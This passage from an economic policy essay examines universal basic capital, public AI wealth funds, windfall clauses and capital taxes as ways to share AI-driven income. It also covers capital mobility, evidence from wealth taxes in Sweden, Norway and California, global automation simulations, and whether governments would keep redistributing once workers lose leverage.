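The government could give people shares directly, either in AI companies or in an index fund that owns a small part of many companies. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the government might limit people's right to sell these shares. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Mark Garman in which large firms would transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone.

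A public investment fund can also keep the shares and pay out dividends. Alaska has done this with oil money for decades, usually paying each person $1,000 to $2,000 a year. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large corporations give shares to such a fund. In April 2026 OpenAI called for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to DLN News (2026). Gizmodo reports that California's governor has asked officials to study universal basic capital (UBC).

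Companies could also promise to share exceptional profits, an arrangement often called a windfall clause. For example, a company might pledge half of any yearly profit above $500 billion. If it then earned $1.5 trillion, it would owe $500 billion, or about $1,850 for each of roughly 270 million American adults. Such a promise is easy to make because it costs nothing while profits are ordinary. But the company could avoid paying by reinvesting its earnings so that it never reported such a profit, and later shareholders would have a strong incentive to challenge the pledge in court.

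Giving away shares now is more reliable, but the amounts under discussion are small. OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains* describes talks about donating 1% to 5% of OpenAI's equity. If a company were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. At a 4% return, that stake would pay each American adult about $7 a year.

### How much capital would it take?

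At a 4% return, it takes $300,000 of capital to produce an income of $12,000 a year. Providing that much capital to each of 270 million adults would take $81 trillion, or about 45% of American households' total wealth of roughly $180 trillion. That is far more than the $49 trillion of corporate shares and mutual funds that the richest tenth of households held in late 2025. Yearly payments of $12,000 to the same adults would total $3.2 trillion, over a quarter of the almost $12 trillion that American workers earned in 2024, according to Prospect.

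Even $81 trillion is too little if the payments have to keep up with a growing economy. A fund that pays out its whole return doesn't grow. To grow as fast as the economy, the fund has to reinvest part of its return, so it needs more capital to make the same first payment.

| Return | Economic growth | Capital per adult if the payment stays at $12,000 | Capital per adult if it grows with the economy |
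|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 8% | 4% | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| 20% | 14% | $60,000 | $200,000 |

UBC becomes much more affordable if full automation raises the return on capital. But if a government waits until then, people will already have lost their wages, and the shares may cost more.

Norway shows that $300,000 per person is possible in unusual circumstances. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts the value of Norway's oil fund at more than $2 trillion. That is over $350,000 for each of about 5.6 million Norwegians. Norway had a large natural resource and a small population. It uses the fund to support the government budget instead of paying dividends to citizens.

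### Where would the shares come from?

A government can take shares, buy them or collect them gradually. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take them through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). Each company could pay by issuing as many new shares as already exist, which would give the public half of the company without requiring any cash. As with other taxes on wealth, investors would have less reason to invest if they expected another such tax.

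The fund could grow to $7 trillion and pay about $1,000 a year per person, according to Value the Markets' *Senator Sanders' Proposal for Public Ownership of AI Firms*. For a half stake in each company to be worth $7 trillion, the companies would together have to be worth $14 trillion. DLN News puts Anthropic's recent valuation at $965 billion. The plan assumes the fund pays out 5% of its value each year. Fast-growing companies tend to reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make these payments. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, a 50% stake would shrink to 30% in ten years.

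Buying shares at the market price avoids confiscation, but the purchase itself doesn't redistribute anything. If investors expect huge profits from AI, the share price already reflects them, and $1 trillion of public money buys only $1 trillion of shares. Any redistribution comes from the taxes that paid for the purchase. The purchase adds to the public's gain only if profits turn out higher than investors expected.

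In Wossnig's simulations, governments that collect enough tax can build a fund from their budget surpluses. A government that promises a UBI without enough revenue falls into a debt spiral, because interest adds to the debt faster than the economy grows.

Santens, who campaigns for a UBI, suggests that large companies give the government new shares each year, equal to 1.5% of their existing shares. The government would sell them slowly and pay every American about $365 a month. Although the plan uses shares, it is a UBI funded by a wealth tax. If the government kept the shares, it would own about 14% of these companies after ten years and 36% after 30.

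### What if people can sell their shares?

Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate UBC shares, because the policy would otherwise stop reducing inequality. Suppose everyone receives one share, and each year 5% of those who still have theirs sell it. After 30 years, only 21% of people would still own their share. Richer families would probably have bought most of the others, and the sellers' children would inherit nothing unless their parents had saved the money from the sale.

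Selling their shares can make sense for people who get a fair price, since they are no poorer on the day of the sale and can use the money to pay for medical treatment or buy a house. The long-run effect on inequality depends on how many sellers spend the money and how many save it. Growiec and colleagues do not model this split.

A ban on sales would also have to cover loans. Otherwise, someone could borrow $200,000 and promise the lender all future dividends, which would amount to a sale. The law would also need a rule for deaths and births, such as returning a share to the fund when its owner dies and giving a new one to each newborn. With these restrictions, a share would be little more than a right to an equal yearly payment that depends on profits, which is very close to a UBI.

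### Growiec and colleagues' comparison

Growiec and colleagues compare UBC with five ways to fund a UBI. They look at inequality in endowments (people's capital, AI software and skills) and in income after taxes and payments. The table summarises the long-run effects compared with no policy. Each effect has the same direction under partial and full automation.

| Policy | Inequality in endowments | Inequality in income |
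|---|---|---|
| UBC | Lower | Lower |
| UBI from a tax on capital or computing power | Unchanged | Lower |
| UBI from selling robot and compute permits | Unchanged | Lower |
| UBI from a tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Lower, but less reliably |
| UBI from a consumption tax | Unchanged | Lower, but less reliably |
| UBI from a tax on AI software or tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last row follows from Growiec and colleagues' prediction that software's share of income shrinks to zero. They prefer UBC, or a UBI that is funded by a capital tax and grows with capital income. Their framework gives only the direction of each effect, so a government can't use it to work out how large a fund or tax it would need.

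It also contains a mistake about UBI. Growiec and colleagues claim that an equal payment doesn't affect inequality by itself, so only its funding matters. The payment does leave the gaps between people unchanged in dollars, but their measure divides each income by the average. Suppose two people have incomes of 1 and 3, and each receives 1 more. Relative to the average, their incomes go from 0.5 and 1.5 to 0.67 and 1.33. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, drops from 0.25 to 0.11. In general, a payment of $T$ multiplies the variance of relative incomes by

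$$\left(\frac{\bar{y}}{\bar{y}+T}\right)^2$$

In this example the Gini coefficient falls by a third, from 0.25 to 0.17, although a footnote in the paper says that it would change slightly.

How a UBI is funded still affects how much it reduces inequality. An equal tax on each person would cancel the payment and leave inequality unchanged. A 20% tax on all income, with the revenue shared equally, would lower the American Gini coefficient from 0.42 to about 0.34 if nobody changed their behaviour. A capital tax that raised the same amount would lower it further, because capital income is more concentrated. The mistake therefore makes UBI look less effective than it is, but doesn't change the ranking of taxes.

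The measure of endowments has a more serious problem because it uses the logarithm of each person's capital, which is undefined for zero or negative amounts. Many people have no wealth or owe more than they own, so the measure can't include those whom UBC would help most. The underlying formula also multiplies each person's endowments together instead of adding up their earnings, so someone with a good salary but no capital would count as having nothing.

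Even without zeros, the measure exaggerates the effect of small grants. Suppose one person has $1 million and another has $1. If each receives $1,000, the variance of the logarithms falls by 75%, although the first person still owns 99.9% of the wealth. The Gini coefficient handles zeros and gives a more sensible answer. By this measure, UBC reduces inequality in ownership in proportion to its size. If the public took 40% of all capital and gave everyone an equal share, the wealth Gini would fall by 40%, for example from 0.75 to 0.45.

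The difference between the first two rows of the table is partly due to accounting. A guaranteed $12,000 a year is worth $300,000 at a 4% return, whether people call it a dividend or a UBI. Growiec and colleagues count the right to a dividend as wealth but not the right to a UBI, even though people could sell neither. The right to a dividend would be more secure if courts protected it as property, because a legislature could cut a UBI in any year's budget.

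In Wossnig's simulations, wealth taxes cut the wealth Gini from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that pays for a UBI barely changes the Gini. This supports the view that redistributing income can leave ownership concentrated. Wossnig values companies at book value, so the result leaves out wealth gained from rising share prices.

### When cash and shares give different results

A UBI and UBC give the same incomes only if the tax that funds the UBI reaches all the earnings a shareholder would receive, including profits that companies retain. The public also has to keep its shares, and private owners have to save the same amount under both policies. Their saving is unlikely to stay the same for long, because a tax takes part of the return on every new investment, while a one-time transfer of shares leaves private owners with the whole return on their later investments.

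Suppose machines do all the work, the economy starts with 100 units of capital, and capital earns 20% a year. Private owners reinvest 70% of their after-tax income, and everyone else spends what they receive. The government either taxes capital income at 40% every year or takes 40% of the capital once and puts it in a fund.

| Policy | Total payments in the first year | Total payments after 30 years | Public share of capital after 30 years |
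|---|---|---|---|
| UBI from a 40% tax | 8 | 90 | 0% |
| Fund that pays out its whole return | 8 | 8 | 1% |
| Fund that reinvests 70% of its return | 2.4 | 122 | 40% |

Growiec and colleagues say that UBC payments automatically keep up with the growing capital stock. In this example, they keep up only if the fund reinvests as much of its return as private owners do or keeps receiving shares in new capital. The fund that reinvests pays less than the tax for the first 24 years, which would be a hard choice for people who had just lost their wages. A government could pay a UBI from taxes while the fund grew.

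Shares also expose people to more risk. If profits halved, a dividend of $12,000 would drop to about $6,000. A fixed UBI would stay at $12,000, but the government would have to borrow or raise taxes to pay it. Linking the UBI to capital income would pass the risk to the recipients. But shares pay most when AI makes capital very profitable, which may be when people lose their wages. Growiec and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood see UBC as insurance for this reason.

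The insurance works only if the fund owns the right companies. If software's share of income shrinks, a fund that held only software companies would receive a falling share of national income. An index fund that also owned chip makers, factories and energy companies would be safer.

A UBI leaves private owners with all their votes, whereas the Sanders plan would give the public voting shares and half the seats on each company's board. Sanders writes, in an article quoted in the Link mailing list's *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the federal government could use these shares and seats to block decisions that harm citizens. This would limit private owners' power but give more power to whoever runs the government. A government that depends on AI profits might also hesitate to regulate the companies. Prospect suggests that the companies may support public funds partly for that reason.

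Public ownership of capital doesn't guarantee that people receive the income. The US government owns shares in several companies, and Fortune (2026) reports that the income from them goes to the government and isn't set aside for any specific purpose. A fund would need a law setting how much it paid out and to whom, and that law could be repealed, as a UBI could.

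## Would redistribution survive mobile capital and concentrated power?

Most of the models behind these taxes and funds assume that a government can collect income from capital and wants to share it. Both assumptions become less reliable as capital replaces labour. Owners may move their machines, profits or themselves abroad, and people who no longer work may lose the political influence that made governments share income.

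### Tax competition

Albrecht's objection to capital taxes, that workers end up paying them through lower wages, applies sooner when capital can move abroad. If investors can earn 5% a year after tax anywhere in the world, and one small country starts to take 20% of the return on machines within its borders, investors need 6.25% before tax to keep machines there. They can get it without saving less, by replacing worn-out machines in other countries until those left are scarce enough to earn that much. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight?*, recalls the result from older research that workers bear the whole tax in the extreme case where capital moves freely and workers can't move at all.

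Governments know this and hold their rates down to keep capital at home, which economists call tax competition. Trammell and Patel think it is probably the main reason governments tax capital income at lower rates than wages.

Full automation would remove a limit on capital outflows. Today, as capital leaves, the return on what remains rises, so the outflow eventually stops. In an AK economy the return would stay the same, so even a small difference in tax rates could eventually drive out all mobile capital.

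### Why automation could make capital more mobile

Trammell and Patel give three reasons to expect capital to become more mobile. The first is that new investment would replace old investment sooner. An investor rarely ships a factory abroad, but can build the next one there. In their example, an investor has equal capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and all new investment then goes to the other. The table shows how long it takes until the low-tax country has twice as much of this capital, if the investor reinvests all earnings.

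| Return after depreciation | Depreciation | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8.3 years |
| 5% | 10% | 2.6 years |
| 20% | None | 2.2 years |
| 20% | 30% | 9 months |

The second row suggests that capital is already fairly mobile, because owners of ordinary equipment have to replace it anyway. Automation would make capital more mobile, but by less than a comparison that ignores depreciation would imply.

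Second, machines would no longer need a local workforce, so a robot factory could be built in an almost empty country, whereas a chip factory today has to be near people who can run it. Third, new technology might let large amounts of capital operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

Tax havens could also become harder to punish. Their economies are small today because their populations are small, so larger countries can impose sanctions on them with little harm to their own economies. If growth depended only on capital, a haven could outgrow the countries that sanction it. A haven that started with 1% of the world's capital and grew by 30% a year, while everyone else grew by 14%, would have more capital than the rest of the world combined after about 35 years. With growth of 5% and 2%, this would take almost 160 years.

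Trammell and Patel conclude that establishing a lasting global capital tax could one day be the world's most pressing problem. Their one hope, which they call tenuous, is that AI could help governments monitor each other and make binding commitments.

Zvi Mowshowitz is less worried about enforcement on Earth. Governments already use capital controls, laws that limit how much money people can move abroad, and powerful countries can impose their will on weaker ones. On this view, the major powers could tax capital if they wanted to. The haven example supports this for the decades in which the major powers would still be much larger than the haven. But they would have to act together, and each would gain by letting the haven's capital in.

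### How rich people have responded to wealth taxes

Most of the direct evidence comes from taxes on people's total wealth. These taxes usually depend on where the owner lives, so avoiding them means moving to another jurisdiction.

In *Taxing Top Wealth*, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025) found that rich Swedes became 30% less likely to leave the country after Sweden unexpectedly abolished its wealth tax, which had taken 1.5% a year of taxable wealth above a threshold. They estimate that raising a wealth tax by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. Estimates from two Danish reforms were similar.

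When business owners left Sweden, employment in their companies fell by a third, mostly because some companies closed. But other Swedish firms absorbed 45% of the closed companies, and few employees suffered lasting losses. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that the departures caused by an extra percentage point of wealth tax lower the country's total value added by only 0.1%.

For each extra dollar of wealth tax, the government loses 22 cents because people leave and 54 cents because those who stay save less, avoid the tax or evade it. Migration is the smaller loss, but if both losses come out of the same dollar, the government keeps only about a quarter of it.

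The Swedish tax exempted unlisted shares and large stakes in private companies, where many entrepreneurs keep their wealth. A tax that included these assets might have driven more entrepreneurs out of the country.

Norway's experience was very different. In 2022 it raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and its dividend tax from 31.64% to 35.2%. Blandhol found that the proportion of households with over 100 million kroner (about $10 million) leaving in a year rose from 0.2% to more than 2%. These households were much richer than most of the Swedes who paid the wealth tax. They could also move to Switzerland and be free of Norwegian tax from the first day.

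In Blandhol's model, the reform eventually reduces wealth tax revenue by more than 80% and output by 1.3%. The revenue forecast is uncertain because the data end in 2022. If 2% of the rich left every year and nobody replaced them, 55% would remain after 30 years, and some of the people who left in 2022 may have moved earlier than they otherwise would have. In the model, a tax of 1% of a firm's market value when its owner emigrates would keep more of the productive owners in Norway and raise total output above its level before the reform.

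Neither study tests whether machines would move. In Norway, most of the business activity stayed when the owners left, although their firms' revenue fell by 12.6% compared with firms whose owners remained. Trammell and Patel expect capital to move more readily than its owners, because they think people care more about where they live than about where their capital is. But a wealth tax gives owners a reason to move themselves, while a tax on robots or data centres would give them a reason to move the machines.

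A national government can also make it harder for people to escape a tax by emigrating. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but a single state can't do this. California's Proposition 40 would have taken 5% of the wealth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had started moving away before that date, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

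Estimates of what the tax would have raised ranged from $30 billion, in a Hoover Institution paper, to about $100 billion, in a paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters. After subtracting the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay, the Hoover paper concluded that California would lose $38.9 billion overall, which implies about $69 billion of lost income tax. The drafter's paper estimates that all of California's billionaires together pay $3.2 billion a year in income tax, so losing $69 billion would take over 21 years even if every one of them left.

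### What holds capital in place

Even fully automated production needs energy, land, chips and customers. Trammell and Patel note that American firms build data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. Countries with cheap energy could therefore tax data centres to some extent without losing them. But the countries with this bargaining power may not be the ones where workers lost their jobs.

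For now, limited access to chips could do more to keep capital from moving to tax havens. A haven that can't make advanced chips has to import them, and the few countries that produce them could refuse to sell. This would stop working once robot factories could make chips anywhere.

Access to its customers is probably the most useful hold an ordinary country has on mobile companies. A company that moves its servers to a tax haven still has to sell to its French customers in France. Growiec and colleagues describe a version of universal basic capital in which companies contribute according to their sales in the country, wherever they produce. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, similarly call for global rules that let each country tax the transactions within its borders. This hold would weaken if households had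 little money to spend, or if machines mostly produced more machines, because access to French households would then matter less to the machines' owners.

### A simulation of 17 regions

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) is the most detailed simulation of these international effects. It models 17 regions that contain 99% of the world's population. People in the model work, save, retire and live for up to 100 years. They belong to one of three skill groups: the top 4% of earners, the next 20% and the remaining 76%. Investors can put their money in any region. Firms choose between an older technology and a newer one that uses more capital and is profitable only where labour is expensive and capital is cheap.

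In the main scenario, labour's share of American income falls ten times as fast as it would otherwise, and the capital share rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. American GDP is more than 70% higher in 2050 than without the change, but world GDP is almost the same. American firms adopt the new technology immediately and attract investment from everywhere, while people save less because they expect to be richer later. Capital therefore becomes scarce and interest rates rise, which slows growth in the regions that haven't adopted the technology. China doesn't adopt it until 2046, because its labour is relatively cheap.

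The gains within the United States are also uneven. Between 2022 and 2060, average yearly pay rises by $10,000 for the bottom 76% and by $350,000 for the top 4%. If the new technology also favours highly skilled workers, everyone in the bottom group born before 2060 is worse off than they would be without AI. In a third version, AI raises productivity more than past automation did, and American GDP reaches about three times its baseline level by 2090.

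Benzell and Ye then test several policies in the United States.

| Policy | Bottom 76% | Others | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 yearly UBI from personal or consumption taxes | Gain | Lose | 2–3% lower by 2050 |
| The same UBI from a corporate tax in one country | Lose | Lose | Lower, no figure given |
| Subsidised and enforced saving for workers under 35 | Those born 1980–2009 gain | Middle group loses | 0.5% lower by 2050, 5% by 2100 |

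The corporate tax fails partly because businesses leave and partly because its base is so small that even a modest UBI would require an extremely high rate. Benzell and Ye say that coordination between countries would make this tax more attractive, but they don't estimate by how much. They mention the diplomatic effort to agree on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. With a minimum that low, other countries could still undercut one that charged 40% to pay for a UBI.

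The saving scheme, called universal basic capital, does little for American growth because the extra savings flow into a world market where they hardly matter. It requires young people to build up their own capital, unlike the plans that would hand out existing shares, so the result is only weak evidence about those plans.

*Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021), which used an earlier version of the model, was more favourable to UBI. It found that with slower automation, a UBI could leave every generation in a region better off. *The Global Transition* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026), which uses a newer version, projects that with very fast automation, the United States would produce 25.3% of world GDP in 2100 and China 16.9%.

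These results rely heavily on the assumption that poorer countries have little reason to automate while their labour is cheap. If AI became cheaper than even low-paid workers, or if firms everywhere could rent it from data centres abroad, it would spread to poorer countries much sooner. Profits could still flow to the countries that own the data centres.

Governments may not want to slow automation even if its gains are uneven. *Automation, Taxes and Transfers with International Rivalry* uses a six-region model in which promoting automation is each government's best choice whatever the others do, unless that government cares mainly about low-skilled households.

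### Countries that own little AI capital

Automation can make a whole country poorer while the world gets richer. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, a poor country uses cheap labour to make goods for export, which rich countries combine with capital. When machines take over some of this work, the price of the poor country's exports falls relative to the price of its imports.

Suppose the world's capital share rises from 40% to 50% and world output grows by 9.6%. A country with 10% of the world's workers and no capital would go from receiving 6% of world income to receiving 5% of a larger total, so its income would fall by 8.7%. A country with average capital per worker would see its income rise by 9.6%. To avoid losing income, a country would need about 35% of the world's average capital per worker.

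Tabarrok's break-even formula describes the same problem for workers within a country, but there a government can tax the winners. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no global institution can tax winners across countries, and that governments care mostly about their own citizens. Countries that export oil or minerals could face a similar loss if AI helped the world use fewer natural resources.

Their result applies to the short run, before owners respond by building more machines. But Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers can lose even in the long run if land or natural resources are scarce enough, because the owners of those resources receive the gains.

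Foreign ownership also makes inequality figures misleading. In the earlier example, four people earned equal wages and one of them owned all the capital, so their incomes were 15, 15, 15 and 55. If foreigners owned the capital instead, all four would receive 15. The Gini coefficient would fall from 0.30 to 0, but the country's income would drop from 100 to 60.

Growiec and colleagues find this effect in their model and note that it would be the same if autonomous AI systems owned the capital. A government should therefore look at its residents' total income as well as the Gini coefficient. The government could tax the 40 before it left the country, but that would bring back the problem of tax competition.

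### Would governments still want to share?

Even a government that could tax the capital might have no reason to share the income. Trammell and Patel summarise an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, so governments that ignored them risked strikes and revolts. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2021 that if AI takes away workers' economic power, they will lose their political power too. A government with robot soldiers could also suppress a revolt without needing human soldiers to obey its orders.

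Korinek and Stiglitz describe what they call the Age of Labor, the period after the Industrial Revolution when workers' economic gains also shifted politics in their favour. They warn that labour-saving technology could reverse this, and that more concentrated wealth could weaken support for redistribution just when people need it more.

People might also give up control without a coup or a revolt. Growiec and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jan Kulveit and co-authors on how competition could push companies to hand more and more decisions to AI systems. Managers would do this voluntarily, because otherwise they would be less profitable than rivals that did. AI systems could eventually decide how to use most of the economy's income, and taxing that income would then depend on their cooperation.

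Trammell and Patel reply that as long as democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier. Today governments let people keep much of what they earn because high pay encourages hard work and new businesses. If machines did all the work, this reason would disappear. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. But taxing capital would still discourage saving.

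They also doubt that people need to be useful in order to have power. The ability to do serious damage can also give people a say, and AI may spread that ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce. They suggest, without describing how, that societies could find a safer way to keep power widely shared, just as people who no longer do physical work stay fit by going to the gym.

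In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Kulveit expects humans' share of useful violence to fall to zero along with their share of capital, so threats would not help them. Mowshowitz adds that once people without capital have no leverage, any support they receive is charity.

### Evidence on power and redistribution

No country has had an economy without workers, so the evidence is indirect. Oil states are probably the closest case, because their governments can get much of their revenue without taxing wages. Norwegian voters control their country's oil fund through parliament. The Gulf monarchies share some of their oil income with citizens but give them little say in how that income is shared. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the new income arrives matter a lot. Still, Norway needs its workers, so it doesn't show that democracy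 would survive without them.

Pensions offer some support for Trammell and Patel's argument. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies pay them large pensions, partly because they vote. But most of them paid contributions while they worked, and younger voters expect to retire too. People who had never had a job would have a weaker claim on these grounds.

California's vote on Proposition 40 shows how owners can influence policy in a working democracy. According to Newsweek, the main opposition committee raised more than $333 million, and opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters. The committee's total was about 0.3% of the $100 billion that supporters hoped to collect, a small expense for the people who would have paid the tax. Voters rejected the measure by 52.9% to 47.1% in a partial count.

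The money may have decided the result, since an October poll had put supporters slightly ahead. But California's governor also opposed the tax, and voters could reasonably worry that billionaires would leave. The vote is therefore weak evidence about what people would choose if they no longer had wages, though it does show that voters won't automatically support a tax that only a few people would pay.

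Owners can also protect their position in less visible ways. Opponents of Proposition 40 backed a second measure, Proposition 42, which would amend the state constitution to ban new taxes on financial assets. It was ahead by 51.7% to 48.3% on 9 November. Meta agreed to give Mark Zuckerberg non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the wealth tax if it passed. The tax would then have reduced his wealth without reducing his control of the company.

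A basic income could also shrink as a share of national income without anyone voting to cut it. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than the economy. Suppose a basic income starts at 20% of national income and grows by 2% a year while the economy grows by 14%. After 30 years, it would buy 81% more but be only 0.7% of national income.
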